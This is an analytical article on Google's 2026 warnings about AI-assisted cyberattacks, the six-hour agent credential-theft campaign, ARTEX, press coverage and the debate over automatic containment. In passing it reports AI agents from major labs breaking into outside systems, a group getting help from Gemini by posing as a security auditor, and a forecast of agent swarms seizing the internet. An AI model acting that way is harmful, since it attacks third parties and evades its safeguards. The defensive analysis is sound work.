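Attackers have used their victims' clouds for free computing power and as a base for attacking others. In the April intrusion that Mandiant investigated, the attacker got in with a leaked token for GitHub, where programmers store code. Short-lived tokens might have prevented that, as might a search for tokens that programmers had left in public files.

Lojo adds its own advice to Google's. It suggests that managed service providers, which run computer systems for other companies, watch for unusual computing costs and review requests to raise a customer's quota, the cloud provider's limit on how much the customer may use. This advice fits the April case well, because the attacker asked for more graphics processors. Quota requests are worth reviewing because they come before most of the spending. However, a company with a busy AI team will see many genuine requests,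 and an attacker who stays within the existing quota never has to make one.

Cloud bills arrive too late to be the main way of detecting misuse. An attacker who runs expensive processors over a weekend has already benefited by Monday, and the victim can at best dispute the charges with the cloud provider. Spending alerts sent within the hour are better, but someone has to be on call to respond to them.

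In the July guidance, Vanderlee and Carrera recommend dividing the network into segments and letting each one connect only to approved outside addresses, to stop malware from contacting its operators. The rule would also have hindered the six-hour campaign. Agents in that campaign scanned large numbers of outside systems from one company's hijacked cloud, and almost none of those systems would have been on the approved list.

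This is perhaps the most useful of Google's measures for protecting other people when one's own cloud is compromised. It is also among the more laborious, because modern software contacts many outside services and an administrator who forgets one will break something. An intruder who gains full administrative control can also rewrite the rules, so the company has to restrict who can change them more tightly than who can run a program.

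### Proprietary models and prompts

Google has given less specific advice on protecting AI models, prompts and research from theft. In May it pointed developers to its Secure AI Framework, a conceptual guide with a toolkit for designing and testing AI systems safely. It also said the most advanced models were highly resistant to direct compromise, and that attackers were targeting the software around them, such as connectors to other data. If so, a firm can protect its models largely by protecting that software, which again means securing packages and credentials.

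A model is a large file, and the controls that protect a customer database also suit it. Few people need permission to copy it, and the company can block very large transfers to unfamiliar addresses. Prompts are harder to protect because they are short, many employees use them, and some sit in ordinary project folders. An extortionist can steal a company's whole collection of prompts in a transfer too small to attract attention.

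Companies also have to consider what their own AI systems can access. Google warned that an intruder who took over a company's internal AI could have it find and collect sensitive documents. Giving an assistant access to every shared folder is convenient for staff, but it would also let the intruder search all of those folders. The natural remedy is to limit the assistant to what the person asking can access, though it will then answer some questions less well.

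Distillation, the copying of a model using its answers, calls for a different defence, because the copier uses the service as any customer would. Limiting the number of prompts per account does little to stop this. Morris reports that some campaigns against Google used thousands of compromised or fraudulent accounts and more than 100 million prompts. With 5,000 accounts, 100 million prompts would be 20,000 per account, or about 220 a day over three months, which a programmer with an AI coding assistant could easily send.

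The AI company therefore has to recognise that the accounts belong together. Google made a suggestion in its May report that would help, although it was addressing a slightly different problem. Hackers were pooling many AI accounts behind a single relay, which spread out their requests and hid who was making them. Google advised AI companies to analyse the network data associated with such relays to spot the whole pool. But honest businesses also send many employees' requests through one gateway, so blocking every relay would cut off paying customers.

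### Detection and response

In a post introducing Mandiant's report on AI risk, Google urged defenders to move away from "static security controls" and towards behavioural analytics, monitoring of requests between programs, and defences that use AI. A static control might compare each file with a list of known malware, which fails when a language model rewrites the malware for every victim. Behavioural analytics instead looks for unusual activity, such as an accounting program that starts reading passwords.

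The advice makes sense, but "away from" is too strong. Blocking install scripts and keeping a list of approved addresses are both static controls, and Google recommended them four months after Mandiant's report. Behavioural analytics also has trouble detecting an intruder who uses a real employee's credentials for things the employee might plausibly do. It produces false alarms whenever people change how they work, and adopting AI agents will change that a great deal.

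GTIG and Mandiant published *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) on 30 October, 52 days after the September report, and presented it as a sequel. They wrote it in response to what they called "machine-speed intrusions". It gives guidance on remediation, which means removing an intruder and repairing the weaknesses that let the intruder in.

ARTEX is an open-source system in which AI agents carry out penetration tests. According to an FBI notice reported in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026), attackers have used it since at least August 2026 against organisations worldwide, in fields from manufacturing to healthcare. The attackers have automated several phases of the intrusion, from studying the target to stealing its data. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) reports that such tools speed up attacks and lower the skill needed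 to carry them out.

Tools like ARTEX can succeed without new techniques by making many attempts and adjusting each one to the last result, as described in *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, a post by the security consultancy TrustedSec. Defenders can exploit this reliance on repeated attempts, and TrustedSec advises them to obstruct it. A simple way is to limit failed logins. If an agent needs 10,000 guesses and the system allows ten an hour, the attack takes about six weeks instead of a few minutes.

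The limit has to apply to the account under attack as well as the address the guesses come from, because the agents in the six-hour campaign changed addresses as they went. If applied carelessly, it lets an attacker lock real users out by deliberately failing logins to their accounts. Still, it slows a fast attacker down without requiring any person or AI system on the defender's side to react quickly.

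Large numbers of attempts also leave evidence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, reports that Amazon executives think the tools leave recognisable traces, but that attackers can still move quickly and blend in. The traces help only if someone sees them in time, and because ARTEX is open source, an attacker can change the parts that leave them.

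Some of the measures Google recommended in July prepare companies for the hours after a security alert. Vanderlee and Carrera advise companies to write incident-reporting deadlines into their contracts with suppliers, so that a supplier can't delay disclosing a break-in. This works for firms that sell software, but the volunteers behind open-source packages sign no contract with the companies that use their code. The measure therefore doesn't cover the attacks that prompted the guidance.

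### What Google did itself

Mitchell reports that Google disrupted several of the campaigns in the September report by disabling accounts and other assets, and used what it learned to improve its models' safeguards and its internal security. In May, Google named two kinds of safeguard for Gemini: classifiers, which are separate systems that check whether a request or an answer breaks the rules, and in-model protections, which come from training Gemini itself to refuse.

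Disabling an account cuts an attacker off at once, but a new account is easy to get. The May report describes a script that UNC6201, a China-linked group, tried to use to register premium AI accounts automatically, bypass anti-bot checks and cancel the subscriptions straight away. Closing accounts delays such a group and makes its work harder, but doesn't keep it out for long.

The safeguards in the model last longer, since they apply to every account. They are hard to get right because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Google found that the group UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and then asked for help finding flaws in routers. A real auditor might send the same request. If Google makes Gemini stricter, Gemini will refuse more attackers, but also more people trying to fix the routers.

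Google also tries to find software flaws before attackers can use them. Its agent Big Sleep searches programs for unknown vulnerabilities, and CodeMender, which Google described in May as experimental, writes fixes. Big Sleep has helped find at least one flaw that attackers were about to exploit, and GTIG stopped the attack. Fixing these flaws protects even people who have never used a Google product, as long as they install the fix. The work is hard to evaluate from outside, because nobody can count the attacks that would have happened if Google hadn't found the flaws first.

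None of this affects attackers who use other companies' models or open-weight ones. Google doesn't believe the criminals behind the zero-day it reported in May used Gemini, so no safeguard in Gemini could have stopped them. GTIG disrupted their plan by finding the exploit and working with the software's maker. In November 2025, Google conceded that there were "no direct mitigations" to prevent attackers from developing their own AI tools.

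### Google's commercial interest

Google advertises its security products and services next to its warnings. The July guidance has a link to Mandiant's services above the text. The September report opens with an invitation to request a product demonstration, placed before the summary. A single sentence in Google's 16 November post describes both attackers' shift to autonomous attacks and how Google AI Threat Defense uses Gemini against them.

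The worry is that Google profits from fear of AI attacks and also decides how frightening to make them sound. It could exaggerate the threat without inventing anything, because GTIG chooses which cases to publish and which to put first, and outsiders can't inspect most of the evidence. Hultquist's sentence is useful to salespeople because it implies that the threat applies to every potential customer. It may also lead companies to conclude that they have to buy AI products to defend themselves.

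But Google also has a commercial reason not to publicize such attacks, because it sells Gemini, and stories about hackers who use Gemini are bad publicity. GTIG published them anyway, including cases in which the model gave an attacker real help. Google may still have exaggerated the threat, but a company that cared only about sales would probably have left out some of these stories.

The July advice is still sound without the products it names. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend Google's scanner for known flaws, a Google service that supplies vetted packages, and a planning framework from Wiz, a cloud security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025. The scanner is open source and the framework is free. A company could replace any of the three with a competitor's equivalent and lose little. The most effective measures, such as the 24-hour wait and the ban on install scripts, are settings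 in software that companies already have, and require staff time but no licence fees.

Other organisations have reached similar conclusions. GitHub, which runs npm and Dependabot, had no reason to change its defaults to help Google's sales, because its owner, Microsoft, competes with Google in cloud computing and security. The FBI, which sells nothing, issued its own warning about ARTEX. Agreement from Cisco Talos and TrustedSec is weaker evidence, because their parent businesses also earn money from security.

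The figures Google cites on malicious packages come from the Open Source Security Foundation, a cross-industry non-profit, which counted 1,444 per cent more of them in 2025 than in 2024, roughly a fifteenfold rise. The foundation counts packages that people identified and reported, so more thorough searching may explain some of the rise, but searching would have had to improve remarkably to explain all of it.

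The November post is harder to defend on these grounds because it presents a Google product, Google AI Threat Defense, as the answer. The product may work well, but a buyer would want evidence, preferably independent, of how many intrusions it stops, how often it raises false alarms and how it compares with cheaper measures.

Most of the July measures make sense whether or not Hultquist was right about how many attackers use AI. A malicious package steals the same passwords whether its author used a chatbot or wrote it by hand, and an expired token is useless to an attacker either way. His claim matters much more for higher-stakes decisions, such as whether to let software shut down parts of a network without human approval.

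## How the security press presented the warning

Many people who make such decisions probably learned of the warning from a short news article. Google lists its report as a 43-minute read, while Gizmodo, eSecurity Planet and Channel Insider list their articles at three minutes each. Journalists had to leave out most of the report, and they kept different parts.

The table compares nine outlets. The fourth column shows whether each reported that Google had not seen fully autonomous attacks. Either the broad version of that statement or the one limited to zero-days counts.

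| Outlet | Emphasis of the headline | Hultquist's statement | Limit on autonomy | Outside view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITPro | All threat actors use AI | In full | No | One, from a security vendor |
| The Hacker News | The six-hour campaign | In full | Not in the opening paragraphs | Further answers from GTIG itself |
| SiliconANGLE | The six-hour campaign | Partly quoted, partly paraphrased | Yes | No |
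| SecurityWeek | Weaker attackers gaining state-level reach | No | No | No |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Coding tools as targets | In full | No | No |
| eSecurity Planet | AI agents as attack tools | No | Yes | No |
| Gizmodo | Silicon Valley's agents helping criminals | No | No | No |
| Mitchell, SecurityBrief | AI-powered attacks in live operations | No | No | No |
| Lojo, Channel Insider | Risk to service providers and cloud customers | Shortened | No | No |

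### Headlines and the report behind them

Only ITPro based its headline on Hultquist's sentence. The headline kept both of his qualifications, "we can assume" and "in some capacity", and dropped his claim about benefit, which is harder to support. But it credited the warning to "Google cyber researchers", which makes one analyst's comment to reporters sound like a research finding.

The other editors had good reason to choose the six-hour campaign instead, since a theft with a number and a time attached is better news than a general remark. An important difference among the headlines about it was whether they mentioned a human attacker. The Hacker News wrote "Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours", which mentions neither a person nor Google. SiliconANGLE wrote that "attackers used AI agents", which is more accurate because a person broke into the cloud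 and gave the agents their instructions.

The difference mattered more than usual that week. Gizmodo began its article with incidents in which swarms of AI agents had launched attacks without a criminal directing them. The latest, involving OpenAI's agents, had come to light only the week before, so someone who saw just the headline in The Hacker News could easily have mistaken Google's case for another one.

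Techzine's headline, *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI*, is close to GTIG's own description, which covers planning and building as well as the theft. But the article itself may merge two cases. It names two instruction files as part of the six-hour campaign, while CyberInsider lists files with the same names on the Recon server, which Google found separately.

SecurityWeek strayed furthest from the evidence. GTIG had compared the scale of one attacker's campaign to that of larger and better-resourced groups. SecurityWeek's article repeats the comparison and adds "such as those affiliated with nation states". That phrase isn't in ITPro's paraphrase of the same passage and may be SecurityWeek's own. The headline turned this into "AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns".

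By that point the coverage had generalized from one attacker to a whole class of attackers, and it described the scale of one theft as "reach", which suggests an ability to get at the same targets as a government. Scale is different from reach. UNC6508 has spied on research institutions for several years, while the six-hour attacker collected passwords in bulk. A listing of the SecurityWeek article on OffSeq's Radar site went further and described weaker attackers as operating at a scale and speed "comparable to nation-state groups". One campaign can't settle whether AI narrows the gap between them and such groups.

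Infosecurity Magazine had better support for its headline, which called AI coding tools "a prime target for threat actors". Google did describe a general rise in attacks on these tools, although The Hacker News reported that TeamPCP was the main cause. Infosecurity Magazine's article ends by presenting Hultquist's statement as a comment on the findings. But Hultquist was talking about attackers who use AI, while most of the article concerns attacks on AI tools and the theft of AI models. A hurried reader could take those attacks and thefts as proof of his claim.

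Gizmodo's headline is about cybercriminals, but the article's examples mostly concern groups linked to governments, and it omits the six-hour campaign, which was probably the work of a criminal. In its subheading, Gizmodo describes hackers in China, Iran and Russia as moving from chatbots to more autonomous systems, but one of its examples supports this poorly. Iranian operators used Gemini to specify the camera angles, lighting and facial textures for fake portraits. Gizmodo presents this as the model working autonomously, while Mitchell describes what seems to be the same activity as using AI to write prompts for image generators. That is ordinary chatbot use, which fits Hultquist's phrase "in some capacity" much better than it fits Gizmodo's subheading.

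Mitchell's own work shows how much the choice of headline matters. On 9 September he published two articles about Google's report on sister sites, one noticeably calmer than the other. The calmer IT Brief version, which he headlined "Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI", includes the limit on zero-days and GTIG's view that the shift was incremental. The SecurityBrief version reports "AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops" and omits both points, though it does mention that Google had seen no successful use of interactive bots in live influence campaigns.

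### How the quotation spread

Google supplied Hultquist's statement to several outlets, and at least one more copied it from their coverage. Lojo, writing in Channel Insider, took it from The Hacker News, with credit, and replaced the middle sentence, about software flaws and agents, with an ellipsis.

Without that sentence, the claim that all threat actors use AI is followed directly by the remark about criminals and their six-hour campaign, so the campaign looks like an example of what attackers in general are doing. In the full statement, the campaign illustrates a forecast about agents, and the claim about all threat actors has no example. Lojo marked the cut and probably made it to save space, but the shorter version is more alarming.

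SiliconANGLE paraphrased the opening claim and wrote that speed worried Hultquist most, which is a fair reading of his statement, although he didn't rank his worries in it. SiliconANGLE also reported his remark about TeamPCP. The  versions of the statement in The Hacker News, ITPro and Infosecurity Magazine don't include that remark, so SiliconANGLE probably had additional material from Google.

Five of the nine outlets in the table carried at least part of the statement, as did Jones in Cybersecurity Dive. All six were repeating one analyst's judgment, so the repetition adds no evidence for it. The number of articles is also misleading because Mitchell's IT Brief article ran on SecurityBrief Asia as well, and one company, TechnologyAdvice, owns both Channel Insider and eSecurity Planet. A search for the story in mid-September would have returned many results, all based on a single Google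 release.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also has an entry on the story in its public database of news reports of harm involving AI. The entry, *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), includes a summary that an AI system wrote from press coverage. According to the summary, attackers use autonomous agents for credential theft, software supply chain compromises and extortion, and have caused "large-scale harm to organizations with minimal human involvement".

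Google's evidence supports only part of this. Agents harvested the credentials, but Google didn't attribute the extortion cases to agents, and UNC6780's attacks on software packages targeted AI tools. The scale of the harm is also unknown. The OECD notes that its entries don't represent its official views. Still, a researcher who counted such entries to measure the growth of AI attacks would, in this case, be counting a machine-generated summary of what journalists had already summarized.

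### Limits and outside views

eSecurity Planet reported the broad version of the limit, as SiliconANGLE did. Morris, who wrote for the National CIO Review, gave the narrower one about zero-days, as did CyberInsider and Mitchell's IT Brief article.

Most outlets that quoted Hultquist didn't report the limit. ITPro, Infosecurity Magazine and Channel Insider printed his claim about all threat actors without it. eSecurity Planet, CyberInsider and the National CIO Review reported the limit but didn't quote him. SiliconANGLE included both. Many readers therefore saw only the broadest claim Google made that day or only the most important restriction on it.

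The omission soon mattered less. Otto reported that on 16 November Google described what it considered the first fully automated AI cyberattack, so readers who had never heard of the limit had an incomplete picture for about ten weeks. Another point still held in November. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, quotes Hultquist as saying that month that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. CyberInsider had made much the same point about the six-hour campaign in September, and Lojo wrote that the main danger was not necessarily the discovery of new flaws. None of the headlines mentioned this, perhaps because attackers using old methods did not seem newsworthy.

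Outside opinion was even scarcer. ITPro quoted Ronald Lewis, head of cybersecurity governance at Black Duck, who said the risks were "evolving faster than many organizations can quantify, measure, and govern" and listed the AI systems that security teams now have to protect. He neither supported nor disputed the claim that all threat actors use AI. Black Duck sells software security tools, so it benefits if companies worry about the security of their software.

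A more useful source would have been another incident response firm, which could have said how many of its recent cases showed signs of AI. Reporters could also have asked Google how many of the groups it tracks it had caught using AI. Google was willing to answer some questions, since GTIG explained to The Hacker News in detail how two of TeamPCP's programs differ. But most of the articles appeared by the end of the day after the release, and the story would have been old by the time another firm had gone through its cases.

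### What the coverage got right

The articles that describe the six-hour campaign are largely consistent on its basic facts. The main exception is SecurityWeek's doubtful attribution of the campaign to TeamPCP.

SecurityWeek also got the history wrong by tracing the problem back to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI system will read. In GTIG's earlier reports, the problem began with hackers asking chatbots for help with code and fraudulent emails. Prompt injection is a way to attack AI systems, so SecurityWeek, like Infosecurity Magazine, blurred the distinction between attacking AI and using it to attack others.

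Several writers were careful not to overstate what the agents did. eSecurity Planet wrote that agents were starting to coordinate parts of attacks "under human direction". Morris concluded that attackers' present advantage "comes from efficiency", because AI reduces the research and coding that people must do by hand. Morris's conclusion is probably the best short description of Google's evidence in the coverage. It is consistent with Hultquist's claim about benefit and doesn't exaggerate the benefit the cases suggest.

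Some outlets included useful details that others left out. SecurityWeek reported that Google had deployed defences against distillation, meant to make a copied model perform worse. Gizmodo quoted GTIG as saying that UNC6508 "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools". This quotation is better evidence for Hultquist's claim than the group's suspected use of victims' computers to run models, because it concerns what the group itself was trying to learn. It also suggests that an experienced espionage group was still working out how to use the technology.

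The headlines reported that attackers were using agents and that one theft had been very fast. They covered what attackers had achieved or threatened, and none mentioned a failure. They left out that the Chinese group had tried to build an automated framework but never finished it, and that most of the state-linked groups used AI for jobs such as translation and research. The failures are useful to a company deciding how much to spend, and how soon, because they show which parts of an attack were still hard to automate.

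## Two industry readings: automate the response, or rely on established controls

Security specialists also disagree about what companies should spend the money on. Some think software must be able to contain an intrusion without human approval, because AI agents can finish an attack before anyone has read the alert. Others think AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks, so companies will gain more from patching, limited permissions and other established controls. Both groups recommend many of the same measures, but they disagree about whether a person should approve containment first. The answer depends on how much harm an attacker does during the wait and how much harm a false alarm causes.

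### The case for automatic containment

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud computing, issued a note on 9 September 2026, the day after Google's report. It called for short-lived credentials, separate identities for AI agents, and containment that doesn't wait for an analyst. Google had already recommended short-lived credentials in July, and few specialists would object to them. Automatic containment is more contentious because it takes a decision away from people.

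Giving agents their own identities makes that kind of containment less disruptive. An agent that works under an employee's login has all of the employee's permissions, the logs may not show which of them did what, and the company can't cut the agent off without locking the employee out. If the agent has its own identity, the company can give it less access and revoke that access without interrupting the employee's work.

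In a typical security team, an alert waits in a queue until an analyst opens it and passes it to someone with the authority to act. Lojo argues in Channel Insider that this process breaks down when an attacker completes reconnaissance, tool-building and credential theft in under six hours. Morris explains that the process used to work partly because attackers took time to move from one task to the next. An intruder who breaks in on Friday night and waits until Monday to look around gives the analyst a weekend to respond, whereas an AI agent can start looking around at once.

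Lojo was writing for managed service providers, which have particular reason to worry about speed because one stolen administrator account or one shared automation tool could expose many of their clients. She advises them to isolate each client's credentials, tighten control over powerful accounts, separate client environments more strongly and speed up their response procedures. She also suggests inspecting the configuration files of AI tools in development projects, where UNC6780's malware hides its instructions.

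Suppose a provider manages 40 clients through one administrator account. A thief who takes over that account can get into all 40 companies. If each client has a separate account, the same theft exposes only one company. The provider's staff then have 40 logins to manage, and if they keep them all in one tool, a thief who takes over the tool can again get into all 40 companies. Separating accounts limits the damage without anyone having to react quickly. Lojo's call for faster procedures also doesn't go as far as the Cloud Security Alliance's position, because a faster procedure can still include a person.

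Hultquist had argued for automation months before his September statement. In early 2026, he said on the FBI's *Ahead of the Threat* podcast that attackers were moving into a "speed game" and that defenders who wanted to keep up were "going to have to automate as well". He said armed forces had already reached that conclusion about physical combat.

Hultquist expected criminals to exploit speed more than spies would. Spies want to stay hidden, and a mistake inside another country's power grid could cause an international crisis, so they have reason to keep their tools under control. Extortionists have to reveal themselves to demand money, so they lose little by being noisy as long as they reach the valuable data before someone stops them. If he is right, fast containment matters most against extortion, which he also called the average organisation's biggest concern.

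His first candidate for automation, though, was patching. He said that when a serious flaw becomes public, companies will have to fix the affected software almost instantly or take it offline until they can. This would close the gap between disclosure and repair that attackers use, but a company that took software offline for every serious flaw would suffer many outages over flaws that no one would have used against it. Automatic patching therefore has similar drawbacks to automatic containment, which happens only after a break-in.

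Other specialists who stress speed are less insistent on removing people from the response. Nichols (2026), in *AI is Already Powering Cyber-Attacks. Can it Power Cyber Defense?*, objects to a response that depends "entirely on human-scale review cycles", and the word "entirely" leaves room for some human review. Nichols runs the security business at Elastic, which sells software for detecting attacks, and wrote in July, before Google's report. Yagub Rahimov, an AI security specialist, said two weeks after the report that human-led defences may struggle to match coordinated swarms of agents. He added that there was no need to panic, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*.

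Steve Wallin of IBM, by contrast, says in Townsend (2026), *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time*, that the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks make zero trust, resilience and recovery more urgent. Zero trust means checking each request for access, even from someone already inside the network. Both zero trust and backups predate AI attacks by many years. A company can accept everything Hultquist says about speed and still spend most of its budget on established controls.

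### The case for established controls

Jiwon Lim, a former intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives one of the fuller statements of this view in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. CSIS published it after Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit zero-days, and before Hultquist's September statement. Lim argues that the Mythos announcement drew attention to the wrong danger. In Lim's view, generative AI mostly adds "speed, volume, and noise" to what attackers already do, and a company that fixates on AI-built zero-days may neglect the stolen passwords that attackers use every day.

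As evidence, Lim notes that 82 per cent of the intrusions investigators detected in 2025 involved no malware, and that the security company Palo Alto Networks found that weaknesses in identity controls played a material part in almost 90 per cent of its investigations. A thief with a working password can log in without malware, so a scanner that looks for malicious files finds nothing. These figures describe intrusions in general, so they don't show what AI changed. But they suggest that weak logins are a bigger problem for a company than the lack of an AI defence product.

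Lim's other main recommendation is layered defence, in which a company assumes that any one control will fail and builds the next one to limit the damage. Many of Mythos's most serious exploits chained several flaws together, and each step gives defenders a chance to notice or stop the attack. Segmenting the network and limiting permissions both add steps.

Suppose an attack on a layered defence has five steps, and the attacker has an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If an agent can try each step three times, its chance of passing a step rises to 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent, and its chance of completing all five rises to about 96 per cent. Layers that would stop most single attempts may therefore do little against repeated ones, unless the failed attempts set off an alarm that leads to action. Layered defence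 gives defenders more warnings, but they still need to respond quickly.

Lim supports some automation, and calls rapid patching with the help of defensive AI an operational necessity. Hultquist said something similar on the FBI podcast. Lim described autonomous attacks as "largely aspirational", but on 16 November 2026, as Otto reported, Google announced what it considered the first fully automated AI cyberattack. The agents in that attack exploited flaws that already had patches, so Lim's advice to patch quickly would still have helped.

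Aaron Walton and Marcus Hutchins, researchers at Expel, a company that monitors clients' networks, made a similar argument in the spring. *The AI threat that’s actually worth worrying about from Q1 2026* (Scholes, 2026) reports their view that AI doesn't change how networks and computers work. They said a company is equally exposed whether an attacker spent three months or three hours writing the malware. Patching, access controls, identity and visibility over machines still determine how bad the damage gets.

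Expel is right that the time an attacker spends preparing makes no difference to a victim once the malware is running. But the time an attacker takes after getting in does matter. A company that needs four hours to respond is much worse off if the intruder finishes in three hours than if the intruder takes three months. Advocates of automatic containment worry mainly about the time after entry, which Expel's argument doesn't address.

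### A debate about different events

The best-known advocates of established controls are several specialists whose views Johnson (2026) collected in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, published by CyberScoop on 17 September. They were discussing whether AI companies could control their own agents, after agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others had broken into outside systems. They were not responding to Google, and applying their arguments to criminals who use agents on purpose takes some care.

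Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said companies could monitor what agents do, restrict their permissions, detect unusual behaviour and build in stronger safeguards. An AI company can do all of this with its own agent. A hospital can't build safeguards into an attacker's agent, but it can restrict its own accounts' permissions and watch for unusual behaviour on its network, so about half of Hartman's list applies to the threat Google described. He also conceded that such controls involve "trade-offs in capability and speed". A hospital that makes its doctors log in more often faces the same trade-offs.

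Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who heads threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, took the incidents seriously but objected to people using cybersecurity as an "excuse" for predictions of doom. He wanted businesses and open-source maintainers to concentrate on hardening their systems. This is compatible with the warning from Hultquist, who predicted that criminals would get faster and did not mention AI taking over the world.

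Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that Anthropic's most capable models couldn't copy themselves and run elsewhere because they need what are effectively supercomputers. Even if he is right, this offers little reassurance about criminals, who don't need to steal a model to use it. They can pay for a subscription, buy someone else's account or download an open-weight model.

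Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in an essay that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might create a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of taking over the whole internet. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei hadn't explained how the exploitation would work, how the botnet would persist or how it would evade the police. Martin's questions are a good test of any forecast about AI attacks, and Hultquist's warning does better on it than Amodei's because Google described an attack that had already happened and outlined how the agents carried it out.

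Martin (2026) had also mocked talk of "machine speed attacks" on 2 September, six days before Google's report, calling the phrase gibberish in a spoof newsletter, *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!* FUD stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt, and security people use it for marketing that frightens customers into buying. The post is satire and offers little argument, but it shows that a respected former official was tired of the phrase before Google and Mandiant adopted a version of it in October.

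Direct replies to Hultquist's statement are scarce. Ronald Lewis's general comment in ITPro comes closest. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, criticized the February edition of Google's AI Threat Tracker. That edition had found no evidence of widespread use of agents by attackers, so his objections don't automatically apply to the September warning. The lack of public criticism doesn't mean that specialists agreed with Hultquist. Many may have thought "we can assume" was too vague and too hard to refute to be worth answering.

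### Ordinary weaknesses at machine speed

Google's *The evolving role of the red team* describes the problem in terms that both camps could accept, because it covers both the weaknesses Lim writes about and the speed that worries Hultquist. A red team attacks its own organisation to find weak points before someone else does. The paper explains that agents are very good at finding weak passwords, credentials left on a disk, and accounts with more permissions than they need. Agents can then use these to move quickly through a network.

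If agents find ordinary mistakes faster, established controls become more valuable. An agent is likely to find a stray password that a human intruder might have missed in a folder of 10,000 files. Google also points out that defenders know their own systems and can run the same tools on them first. A company can search its disks for passwords when it isn't under attack, and a mistake in the search won't shut anything down.

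The FBI podcast described break-ins that could have been prevented without an automatic defence that reacts in seconds. Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's Cyber Division, cited Mandiant's finding that criminals had broken into customers of Snowflake, a data storage company, with credentials that had been on criminal markets since 2020. Some of those credentials still worked years later, although their owners had had plenty of time to change them.

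But companies that rely on established controls still need containment. People forget to replace passwords, suppliers ship bad updates, and zero-days have no patch. When one of these lets an agent in, the company has to decide whether to cut off the account or machine straight away or ask someone first.

### An invented theft of 6,000 credentials

In an invented example, an attacker's agents steal 1,000 credentials an hour from a company for six hours and then stop. If the company contains the attack after 30 minutes, the agents have taken 500. After four hours, they have taken 4,000. If the company waits until the next day, they have taken all 6,000, and it is too late to reduce the number stolen.

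Responding the next day instead of after four hours adds only 2,000 thefts, because the attack ends on its own after six hours. By this measure, a company that cuts its response time from two days to one gains nothing. A faster response helps only if it comes before the attack ends. This is the best argument for automation, because people who respond moderately faster may still be too slow to stop a six-hour attack.

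A count of stolen credentials doesn't show how long the attacker can use them. If containment also cancels every stolen credential at once, and "the next day" means 24 hours after the theft began, one can add up the hours for which the attacker holds each working credential. In the last column, each credential lasts an hour, so a stolen one works for another half-hour on average.

| Company contains the attack after | Credentials taken | Usable hours if they don't expire | Usable hours if they expire within an hour |
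|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 500 | 125 | About 104 |
| 4 hours | 4,000 | 8,000 | About 1,830 |
| 24 hours | 6,000 | 126,000 | 3,000 |

The 126,000 hours come from 6,000 credentials that the attacker has held for an average of 21 hours each. With expiry, each credential works for only half an hour, so the total falls to 3,000 hours. That is a 42-fold reduction for a company that doesn't notice the theft until the next day. Expiry makes little difference to a company that responds in 30 minutes, because most of the credentials would still have been working when the company cancelled them.

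Expiring credentials are probably the better choice for a company that can't watch its systems at night. They limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential, much as a fast response would, without the risk of mistaking an employee for a thief. But someone has to change every program that expects a permanent key, and a fault in the system that issues new credentials can stop everything that depends on it.

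Fast containment still does better in the table, but only because the company can cancel what the attacker stole. In the real six-hour campaign, the credentials belonged to third parties, so the owner of the hijacked cloud could have stopped the agents by shutting down their machines but couldn't have cancelled the credentials. If containment after 30 minutes stops the theft but cancels nothing, the 500 stolen credentials give the attacker 11,875 usable hours by the end of the first day. That is about four times the usable hours from all 6,000 credentials when they expire within an hour and nobody responds until the next day.

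The two measures protect against different failures. Only the owner of the hijacked cloud could have ended the theft early, while making the credentials expire was up to their owners. However good its own response is, a company has to rely on expiry for protection from break-ins at other firms.

The usable hours can also mislead, because an agent may need a credential for only one minute to copy a customer database or create itself an account that doesn't expire. A credential that lasts half an hour is then as useful to the agent as one that lasts a month, so the number of credentials taken is a better measure of the harm. The company that responds in 30 minutes loses the data exposed by 500 credentials, while the one that waits loses the data exposed by 6,000, and expiry doesn't help either of them much. Limited permissions would help both by reducing what each credential can open and preventing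 its use to create new accounts.

### What a false alarm costs

Automatic containment went wrong on a large scale in April 2025. Microsoft had given Entra ID, the service many organisations use to manage staff logins, a feature that acts on reports of leaked credentials. According to Field Effect's *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025), on the evening of 18 April administrators began to see alerts that their users' passwords had turned up on the dark web or elsewhere. The system locked the accounts automatically.

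The alerts were false. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that the feature flagged legitimate users as high risk in numerous organisations, and that Microsoft blamed errors in its internal logging of tokens. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that administrators had suspected a mistake because some affected accounts had passwords that weren't used anywhere else, and that Microsoft was giving users differing explanations.

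One of the people locked out was an experienced administrator. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes how, on a Saturday morning, he traced the block to a feature he had never come across. He found in the logs that an automatic Microsoft process had installed it in his organisation's system at about five that morning. It was Easter weekend, when many companies would have had few people available to unlock accounts.

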